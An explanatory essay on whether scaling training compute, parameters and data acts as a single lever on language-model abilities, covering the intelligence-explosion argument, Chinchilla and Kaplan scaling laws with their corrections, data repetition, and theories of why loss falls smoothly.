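# Scaling compute, parameters and data as a single lever on the broad abilities of language models

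## The objection, the reply and what would count as a lever

In machine learning, scaling means training a model with more computation, more adjustable numbers and more data. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have relied on it for most of a decade. Successive models have generally been larger, trained for longer, and better at mathematics, programming, translation, factual recall and many other tasks.

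This pattern bears on an older argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would start an "intelligence explosion", with each generation building a more capable successor. Critics object that "intelligence" is only a summary of how test scores vary together, not a property that a machine could increase in itself. The obvious reply is scale, since engineers do increase it and many abilities seem to rise when they do. The dispute is then over whether increasing scale really does raise many abilities, and whether an AI system could increase it for itself or its successors.

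### How a language model comes by its abilities

A model is a program whose numbers, called parameters, are set by training rather than by hand. The lecture slides *Stupid learning leads to smart models* (2026) begin with about the simplest case, a straight line that predicts a person's systolic blood pressure from their age. The line has two parameters, its slope and its height, and training means finding the pair of values that minimizes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Larger models have to be trained numerically, by gradient descent, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A small network in the same slides, with ten possible outputs, has 105,506 parameters, and the loop that trains it takes a few lines of code. The largest language models have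 many billions of parameters, but the loop that trains them is much the same.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it. The pretraining loss is the average error of those predictions on text the model has not seen, calculated as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a probability of one half would reduce the loss to about 0.69. After pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards or penalises its attempts. They then test what the model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed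 sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For a standard dense transformer, the network design in which every parameter takes part in handling every token, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts a token, and in about four more operations when the procedure works out how to adjust it. Ten billion parameters and one trillion tokens therefore come to about 6 × 10²² operations. So do one billion parameters and ten trillion tokens, and that is a different model. Compute is a single number that covers at least two choices, which is worth remembering whenever someone describes it as a single lever.

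### Good's argument and what it assumes

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for an intelligence explosion its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In a passage that the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in full in *The Singularity* (2010), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

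Chalmers recast the argument as a repeating step. If people build a machine that exceeds their own intelligence by some amount δ, and any such machine can build another that exceeds it by at least δ, then a long enough chain of machines ends far above the human level. The argument depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if each gain led to one only half as large, in which case an infinite series of gains starting at 10% would compound to an improvement of about 21%. It would also fail if more intelligent systems were no better at design. Whether the gains would stay proportionate is a question for mathematical models of growth, and some philosophers doubt that they would.

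Chalmers openly states an earlier assumption, that intelligence exists and that systems can be compared by how much of it they have. The choice of scale also matters, because an argument that succeeds for one measure of intelligence will nearly always fail for some rescaled version of it, such as its logarithm. The measure therefore has to match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

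### The objection from variation

The usual evidence that intelligence is one thing is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman found a correlation of 0.67 between pupils' results in French and in English. He found a correlation of 0.88 between French and the general factor, or *g*, a single score inferred from all the subjects together. In the simplest model, each test score is a multiple of *g* plus something specific to that test, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their correlations with *g*.

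The correlations are real, but they describe how people differ from one another, and accepting them doesn't commit anyone to the view that *g* is a physical thing in the brain. They may have one cause or many, and Chalmers notes an argument by the statistician Cosma Shalizi that *g* is a statistical artifact. Even if *g* summarizes the differences well, it may not be something that anyone can increase.

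As an analogy, suppose engineers who want to build the first heavier-than-air flying machine start by testing pigeons. They measure speed, turning radius and endurance, find that pigeons good at one tend to be good at the others, and extract a "Fly-Q" that predicts each measurement better than the other measurements do. The Fly-Q might be sound, but it would be nearly useless to the engineers because every pigeon in the sample has wings. Features that all the pigeons share can't explain the differences between them, and those features are most of what the engineers need to know about.

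The analogy does not show that general ability is a myth. It can equally shift attention from differences among people to the difference between people and chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and humans are better at learning a huge range of things for which evolution gave them no instinct, from shipbuilding to number theory. That comparison is better evidence that many abilities can improve together when one thing increases. But it is a single comparison between two species that differ in many ways, so it cannot show whether brain size caused the difference in ability.

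### The reply from the "bitter lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. Researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs because the available computation hardly changes during a typical project. Over a slightly longer period it grows enormously, and methods that can use the extra computation work better.

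Defenders of the intelligence explosion used this in their reply. Translation, search, question answering and programming assistance once required separate systems, each with its own specialists. Large language models can do all of these to some degree after one training procedure, and they improved across the range as developers enlarged the networks and trained them on more data. On this view, it does not matter whether intelligence is an essence or a loose bundle of correlated abilities, because engineers have found a way to improve the abilities together.

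Critics answered with a "football quotient", the average of a player's scores for dribbling, shooting, heading and other skills. It would predict quite a lot about who plays well, yet two players with the same quotient can have quite different skills. One might be tall and good in the air, the other fast and poor in defence. The average predicts as well as it does because people are built alike. Nearly all have working vision, long-term memory, language and control of their limbs, so few people who take a test lack a whole faculty. AI systems differ much more than people do. In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, might have done very well in a written exam on football, but it could not have played a match. It also had no long-term memory. Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to play the game Minecraft, learned to mine diamonds but could not build a house, because it could barely see what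 it was doing.

A good reply to this objection concedes that AI systems may have no general factor of the human sort, with one large exception, the raw amount of computation. Human *g* correlates even with reaction speed. That would be odd if each ability ran on its own machinery, but it is less odd if the whole brain uses the same basic design of neuron, which varies a little from person to person. Computation, and the efficiency of the software that uses it, could have a similar role in AI. After all, the big advances in language models had come from larger models and more data, without a new module for each new skill.

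The reply is a conjecture about causes. Factor analyses of models' scores cannot settle it alone, and the later history of those 2023 examples does not settle it either. Developers have since given language models image input, tools and memory stores, and many of the gaps have narrowed. But adding a part differs from enlarging a design, and progress from added parts is evidence for engineering in general more than for scale.

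The explosion argument depends less on a single quantity than Good's wording suggests. Chalmers restated it without intelligence, using two capacities, G and H. G can be any capacity for which an increase brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H can be any capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then G explodes, barring disasters or a decision to stop, and so does H. G might be programming ability, and H some kind of reasoning. The link between them has to hold only within one type of system, so the argument doesn't have to settle questions such as whether GPT-3 is cleverer than a self-driving car.

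Critics can fairly object that if designing AI takes a dozen separate skills, a machine that improves at three of them may still be limited by the other nine. Increasing a single quantity that improved all twelve would remove this difficulty, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that scale is such a quantity.

It also has a drawback that its defenders do not always consider. Sutton attributed the bitter lesson to the continued exponential fall in the cost of computation, which comes largely from the chip industry. If cheap computation drives progress and ingenuity matters less, then a more ingenious researcher, human or machine, has less to contribute. In 2010 Chalmers took the opposite view, that the bottleneck was software and the right algorithms were still to be found. That premise fits better with self-improvement, but it is harder to reconcile with treating scale as the lever.

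### Levers and gauges

Warm heated rooms tend to have both high thermostat settings and high thermometer readings. Turning up the thermostat warms the room, but warming the thermometer with a thumb changes only the reading.

Philosophers have made this difference precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories on which a cause is, roughly, something that can be manipulated to change its effect. Its standard example is a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure makes the needle fall and also brings storms, so someone who sees a low needle should expect a storm, but pushing the needle down does not make a storm more likely. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with *X* for the needle and *Y* for the storm, P(*Y* | *X* = low) differs from P(*Y*), but P(*Y* | do(*X* = low)) equals P(*Y*). The "do" means that an outside intervention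 set the value.

Not every way of setting a value will serve. The philosopher James Woodward, in an account from 2003, lists four conditions on an intervention, and they translate well into a test of training compute as a cause of ability:

- The intervention alone must fix the value. Someone must choose the amount of compute, in place of whatever normally determines it.
- It must not affect the outcome by another route. The encyclopedia's example is a drug trial in which patients recover because of a placebo effect. A larger budget that also pays for cleaner data has the same flaw.
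- It must not itself result from something that affects the outcome by another route. A well-run laboratory may attract money for compute and also have better methods.
- It must leave the other causes of the outcome as they were, which here means the same network design, the same mixture of text and the same later training.

A comparison of published models from different companies and years can easily break the last three conditions. An experiment in which one team trains a series of models that differ only in size and data comes much closer to meeting all of them. The size of an effect also depends on the circumstances. In a deterministic case, the effect is the outcome under one setting of the lever minus the outcome under another, in the same circumstances, so a tenfold increase in compute may help one network design a lot and another only a little.

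### Three tests

A lever here is a quantity that someone can set at will and whose setting changes many abilities together. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but it is not a lever because nobody can adjust it. For an intelligence explosion, an AI must at some point be able to set the quantity.

A lever must be something engineers can set at will. Parameters and training tokens look promising, since engineers choose both before a training run begins, within the limits of their chips, money and usable text. Pretraining loss cannot be set directly, because it results from the choice of model size, data and method. It may lie on the causal path from compute to ability, or it may be closer to an indicator of ability than a cause. An average benchmark score is an even weaker candidate, because a developer can raise it by training on the test questions without improving the broad abilities it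 is meant to measure.

**Does it act broadly?** Each ability needs its own comparison, because a few large gains can raise an average even if most abilities don't improve. Chalmers warns that a measure of intelligence may correlate strongly with a capacity to calculate and much less strongly with wisdom. The abilities that matter most for Good's argument are those used in AI research, and a lever that raised nearly everything except those would not start an intelligence explosion.

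The concept of a cause doesn't rule out an AI operating the scaling lever. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an intervention needs the right causal features, but it doesn't need a human to carry it out. The obstacles are practical, since scaling up usually means training a successor, which takes chips, electricity, data, money and permission. An AI may be able to avoid some of them. Chalmers observed that if AI came from machine learning, people could soon go further by improving the learning algorithm and by extending the learning process. Extending the process takes more chips, electricity and money, but an AI could work on the algorithm using chips that are already available.

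## Training experiments that vary parameters, data and compute

Researchers can vary the scale of a language model directly, which they cannot do with the size of a brain. They train dozens or hundreds of models with different numbers of parameters and amounts of text, keep the rest of the procedure nearly the same, and compare the losses. These experiments are the strongest evidence that scale causes improvement because they come closest to meeting Woodward's conditions for an intervention.

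Researchers call the formulas that they fit to such results scaling laws. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarize what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism. Scale can still work as a lever without a full explanation, but the lack of one makes it risky to trust a formula far outside the range in which someone has tested it.

### The first power laws

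Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, set the pattern with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their transformers ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law in each input, so that multiplying the input by some amount always multiplied the loss by the same factor:

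- L ∝ N^−0.076, when the model has plenty of data
- L ∝ D^−0.095, when the model is large and training stops before the loss on unseen text starts to rise
- L ∝ C^−0.050, when the experimenters divide the compute between model and data in the best way

These exponents are small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, a little over a million. Scaling parameters by the same factor reduces the loss slightly more when data are abundant. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many. It attributes the result's influence to the range over which the power laws held, which let developers use cheap small models to predict the performance of expensive large ones.

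Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and varied the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A network with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. This supports treating scale as a single lever, because it makes it less likely that the larger models did better through some lucky detail of their design.

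They also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and other text that the models had not trained on. This loss was higher than on the web pages, but it fell almost in parallel as the models grew. So the effect was broad at least in that it carried over from one kind of writing to another.

It was already clear in 2020 that scale was more than one input, because returns diminished if either parameters or data stayed fixed while the other grew. The best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.73, and the amount of data as only C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be more than five times as large but trained on less than twice as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

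### Chinchilla's correction

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind studied the same question with larger models and got a different answer. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between parameters and data.

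They began by taking models of fixed sizes, training each for four different lengths, and recording which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Next they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and varied the model size within each. Every budget produced a valley. Small models had too few parameters, large ones saw too little text, and the best size lay between them. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

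L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because a writer's next words cannot be predicted with certainty. The A term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the B term is the loss added by finite training data.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (DeepMind, 2022) used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with training compute. They gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, far below the 0.73 reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (OpenAI, 2020). The lower exponents imply that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate. At DeepMind's compute budgets, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

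Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers gradually reduce it during training, and Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, planned for about 130 billion tokens, for nearly all their runs. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned to stop there, so the comparison underestimated how well models perform when trained on less data. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend curves slightly as models grow.

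Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, later traced the gap mainly to three other choices in the older study. That study left out the computation in the network's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and did not tune the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) to each model's size. They found that matching the later reduction of the learning rate to each run was not essential.

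Comparisons between models of different sizes are fairer when each model is trained with settings that suit its size, because the same settings suit some models better than others. Raising scale well therefore requires knowing how to adjust other settings along with it.

In a direct test at 10²¹ operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.74 billion, which was close to the size the older formula recommended. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and performed clearly better. This comparison is less controlled than the 400 smaller runs, because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer, a slightly different mixture of text and a modified tokenizer. Still, most of the gain appears to have come from dividing the same compute better between parameters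 and data. An AI system could in principle find a similar improvement in method without more chips.

The correction also eased a problem that Kaplan and colleagues had noticed in their results. If data grew as slowly as they recommended, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. They estimated that the conflict would arise at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that this point might mark the best performance transformers could reach. If data instead grow as the square root of compute (C), the loss predicted by their data formula falls as C^−0.0475, almost as fast as the loss predicted by their compute formula, and the conflict mostly disappears.

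### An error in the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which are still widely quoted but are not the best fit to the experiments. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they reconstructed about 240 of the runs from a figure, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. The published formula fitted these points poorly, and the published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

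The cause was mundane. The fitting program averaged errors where it should have summed them, which made it stop too early, and rounding the constants for publication made matters worse. One of the lead DeepMind authors confirmed the early stopping. The refitted formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The published constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the other two methods and the way DeepMind trained Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20, which is consistent with both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later found that the reported parameter counts differed by as much as 15.2% from those implied by the networks' dimensions. The ratio stayed near 20 with either set of counts.

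The paper's central finding holds despite two separate mistakes, but the mistakes made its constants unreliable, so anyone extrapolating from them should be careful.

### Raising one input, then both

The formula predicts the effect of raising parameters alone, data alone, or both. With Chinchilla as the starting point, the published constants give a parameter penalty of 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083 and a data penalty of 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163. Adding E gives a predicted loss of 1.937.

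Increasing the parameters tenfold reduces only the parameter penalty, to 0.038, and increasing the data tenfold reduces only the data penalty, to 0.086. The table gives the predicted loss for these and some other settings, with compute relative to Chinchilla's.

| Setting | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.9× | 1.993 | 2.000 |
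| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10× parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10× | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| 10× data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10× | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| 10× both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 100× parameters | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 100× | 1.871 | 1.909 |
| 100× data | 70 billion | 140 trillion | 100× | 1.818 | 1.913 |
| Unlimited parameters | no limit | 1.4 trillion | no limit | 1.853 | 1.892 |
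| Unlimited data | 70 billion | no limit | no limit | 1.773 | 1.899 |

Increasing only parameters or only data can reduce the loss only so far, and the limit depends on the amount of the other. With the refitted constants, increasing both tenfold gives a lower loss than increasing either one without limit. The published constants give the same result for parameters but overstate the benefit of increasing data alone, so that a hundredfold increase in data does nearly as well as a tenfold increase in both. This comes from the same fitting error as the mistaken ratio of 70, which also overstated the value of data.

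Developers can treat compute as a single lever if they know roughly how to divide it between parameters and data and have enough fresh text. The division doesn't need to be very precise. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only about 20% more compute to reach the same loss. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) reports that, for models trained on chemical notation instead of prose, 20 tokens per parameter gives a loss within 1% of the best, even though the best model size grows faster with compute than the best amount of data.

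A hundredfold increase in compute, split evenly between parameters and data, lowers the predicted loss by only 4% to 6%, because most of that loss is E, which no model can remove. The part above E falls by half or a little more. Which percentage matters depends on how loss relates to ability, which the formula doesn't cover.

### What developers use now

The 2020 and 2022 formulas are now mostly starting points. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Meta that proposes a revised formula, reports that frontier laboratories rely almost entirely on simpler curves that relate loss to compute alone. These laboratories fix the ratio of tokens to parameters, so the compute budget determines both the size of the model and the amount of training data. They then train a series of small models at that ratio and extrapolate the curve to the large run. The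 Chinese developer DeepSeek has described this practice publicly.

Many developers also depart from the best ratio on purpose by training a smaller model for longer. For a given loss, such a model costs more to train but less to run.

The additive formula has a further fault. It assumes that extra data help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau and colleagues tested this on two large sets of training runs and found that extra data lowered the loss more when the model was larger. They proposed

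L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which becomes the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. For runs larger in both respects than any used in the fit, the revised formula reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's own set. On the other set it barely helped, reducing the error from 2.5% to 2.3%. The two formulas also disagree more and more about the best ratio as compute grows, and at the scale of frontier models their answers differ by a factor of a hundred. The ratio of 20 is well supported at the budgets that researchers have tested, but it is not a constant of nature. For the lever, the interaction between the inputs strengthens the case that they have to rise together.

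### When the text repeats

The calculations above all assume that each additional token is new. A developer who runs short of text has to train the model on some of it again, and each full pass through the data is called an epoch. Chinchilla's training in 2022 already included a small amount of repetition, with about 3.4 epochs on Wikipedia.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues ran a large set of controlled experiments and found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data, which Cuervo and Marxer (2024) set out in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*:

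D′ = U + U·r\*·(1 − e^(−r/r\*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of extra passes, and r\* is a constant, fitted at 15.4 for text. Four epochs, or three extra passes, are equivalent to training on about 3.7U fresh tokens, so little is lost. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to only about 10.6U. More repetition can never raise the total above (1 + r\*)U, or 16.4 times the unique data. Adding computer code to the training text can extend the supply further, by about a factor of two in Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments.

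More recent results suggest that repeating data can do harm, which the formula for D′ does not allow for. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained small models for one to sixteen epochs and compared each with a model of the same size that read only fresh text. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as new data. But about a quarter of the repeated runs for which they had a comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

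They found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with fresh text and the same compute, depends mainly on one quantity:

z = r·N/U, with extra loss ≈ 0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte.

For example, with 300 million parameters and a billion unique tokens, four epochs give z = 0.9 and a penalty of about 0.018 bits per byte, while sixteen epochs give z = 4.5 and a penalty of about 0.10. For the same unique text and number of epochs, the penalty is higher for a larger model. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion.

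With half a billion unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Within the range of the experiments, any use of more compute than this raised the predicted loss, because a larger model and more epochs both increase z.

These were small models with one training recipe, and better methods can move the limit. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that text diffusion models, a different design, outperform the usual next-token predictors when data are scarce. The way developers repeat text also matters. Chai and Xiong kept the number of tokens and repeats the same but raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte by replaying each portion of the data several times in a row, which is far larger than the penalties in the example above.

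In an intelligence explosion, a machine with more chips but no more text could scale up compute and parameters but not data, unless it found or produced useful new data. This is a practical limit because the supply of human text is finite.

### The kind of text

D is a count of tokens, and a model can learn very different amounts from two collections with the same count. The scaling experiments avoid this problem by keeping the data mixture fixed, so their constants are specific to the mixture used.

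The best split between parameters and data seems fairly stable across ordinary text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on two other datasets, and the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 on a web corpus and 0.53 on computer code. However, Besiroglu and colleagues note DeepSeek's finding that higher-quality data require fewer tokens per parameter.

Language models trained on speech improve with scale much more slowly than those trained on text. Cuervo and Marxer trained more than 50 models on recorded speech, without any text, and found that loss again followed a power law. But on a test of grammar, a speech model would need more than a thousand times the compute to match the gain that a text model gets from ten times the compute. Training on synthetic spoken children's stories also produced better results on story comprehension than training on the same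 number of tokens from audiobooks. The gain from a tenfold increase in compute therefore depends on the training data, even within language, and choosing better data can match the effect of a large increase in compute.

### How far the fits reach

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found power laws in carefully tuned models of only a few million parameters, but advises caution in extrapolating from them. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered go up to 16.2 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens. Chinchilla itself therefore had more than four times as many parameters and training tokens as any of these runs, and the tenfold example above has more than forty times as many. The losses in the table illustrate how the formula behaves and are not forecasts.

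A better test is to fit a formula to small runs and compare its predictions with the results of larger ones. Delphi, a series of 88 runs by Will Held and the Marin Community that all share one recipe, allows this. The small runs used up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and the largest used 10²³, about 333 times as many. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts of the seven largest runs. The Delphi team's own forecast had an average error of 0.018 nats of loss, compared with 0.149 for a standard Chinchilla fit to the small runs.

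The accurate forecast would be hard to explain if the relation between scale and loss were an accident of the small models. The inaccurate forecast's error is larger than the whole predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute in the table above. This comparison is rough because the two studies measured loss on different text, but it suggests that the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

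The LessWrong post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates that the largest recent training run used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, some 13,000 times as many as the largest run in Delphi. It also assumes that frontier models are sparse, with only a fraction of their parameters handling each token, so formulas for dense models do not directly apply to them. Laboratories have their own records at this scale, but the well-controlled public experiments are much smaller.

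### Loss and ability

These experiments measure a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text. Lower loss is not useful in itself, and Kaplan and colleagues listed its link to performance on useful tasks as an open question. They compared loss to the size of an economy, a measure that can rise smoothly without identifying the technologies behind the growth.

The model card for one of the Delphi runs, Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), reports that scores on its harder measures stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Below that level, an experimenter who looked only at the scores would see almost no effect of scale.

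A falling average error can also hide uneven progress. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) trained 255 models under matched compute budgets and measured performance on different kinds of text separately. As compute grew, the gaps between academic subjects narrowed. The gaps between regional dialects of English changed depending on how many people speak them, so more compute did not benefit all speakers equally.

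Chinchilla, which reached a lower loss than Gopher, is an early indication that lower loss can improve a model's abilities. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. It did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Those exceptions may be noise, since only two models were compared, but they are close to the skills that AI research needs.

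## Theories of why loss falls smoothly and what that implies for skills

Scaling experiments show that average prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, but they do not explain why. An explanation could also show how a single input, scale, improves so many abilities, and which ones it might not improve. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none is settled. According to Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, the leading hypothesis is that scaling laws reflect statistical structure in the data and not just the learning algorithm.

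### Finer resolution on a surface

Suppose someone covers a hilly landscape with flat tiles, each tilted to match the ground beneath it. Smaller tiles follow the ground more closely, but halving their width takes four times as many. In d dimensions, it takes 2^d times as many.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, applied this reasoning to neural networks, with parameters in place of tiles:

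- A network with N parameters can divide the data into about N cells, so the width s of a cell shrinks as N^(−1/d).
- Inside each cell the network fits a flat piece, and the gap between that piece and a smooth curve grows as s².
- The usual loss functions behave like the square of the gap, so the loss above its floor grows as s⁴.

The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d). The relevant d is much smaller than the number of pixels in an image, because a trained network keeps only the features that matter for its task. The compressed data lie on a surface called a manifold, and Sharma and Kaplan estimated its dimension from the distances between neighbouring points in a network's internal layers. A high dimension would explain why the exponents for language are so small. It would also explain why the power laws hold over such a long range, since doubling the resolution takes an enormous number of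 extra parameters.

Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to copy random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, which let them control the dimension. The measured dimension was close to 4 divided by the exponent, as the theory predicts. A simple image classifier also matched, but language models did not. The exponent of 0.076 from early language models implies a dimension of about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a small version of GPT-2. This does not refute the theory, which only requires an exponent of at least 4/d, where d is the dimension. But the 0.076 comes from a fit that ignores the part of the loss no model can remove. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of about 0.35 allows for that part and implies a dimension of only about 12, even further from the measurement.

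Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the account to data, since extra training examples also shrink the gaps between known points. When they merged the 100 categories of a photograph dataset into broader ones, the networks' performance changed, but the exponent for data did not. Adding noise to the photographs did change the exponent. They suggest that the networks mostly learn the structure of their inputs and little that is specific to the task. If the same were true of text, finer resolution would help with every task that draws on the same representation. However, people ask language models to do a much wider range of tasks than sorting photographs into coarse or fine categories.

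Even under this theory, abilities may improve at different rates. When Sharma and Kaplan combined a teacher with three inputs and a teacher with six, the scaling exponent for the combination followed that of the six-input teacher. The more complicated part of the data slowed the average improvement, while the simpler part could improve faster.

### A long list of skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from separate pieces of knowledge instead of a smooth surface. They suppose that predicting text requires a very long list of facts and skills, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and training acquires the most useful first. If the *k*-th quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), a model that has the first *n* quanta has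 an average loss of about

L = a + (b − a)·n^−α / (α·ζ(α+1)).

Here *b* is the loss on tokens whose quantum the model lacks, *a* is the loss once the model has it, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to N, and the loss above *a* falls as N^−α.

A small example shows how sudden changes can produce a smooth average. Let α = 1, so that the second skill is useful a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. Each skill takes one million parameters, and the loss is 1 on tokens that need a skill the model lacks and 0 on all others.

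| Parameters | Average loss | Loss on skill 3 | Loss on skill 20 | Loss on skill 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.392 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 million | 0.240 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 million | 0.135 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 million | 0.071 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 million | 0.037 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 million | 0.019 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 64 million | 0.009 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The model with 16 million parameters has not learned skill 20 at all, while the model with 32 million has learned it completely. The average loss does not show this jump, and falls by almost half with each later doubling.

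Michaud and colleagues produced the same pattern with real networks. They built a dataset of 500 puzzles and made some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether three particular positions in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law, so the mechanism works at least in data designed to suit it.

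The evidence from language is weaker. In Pythia, a public series of models of different sizes, the loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. With enough quanta per token, though, the theory can fit almost any gradual curve, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. As a rough way of finding the quanta, they also grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would change the smallest model's parameters. The group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but is a weak test of it.

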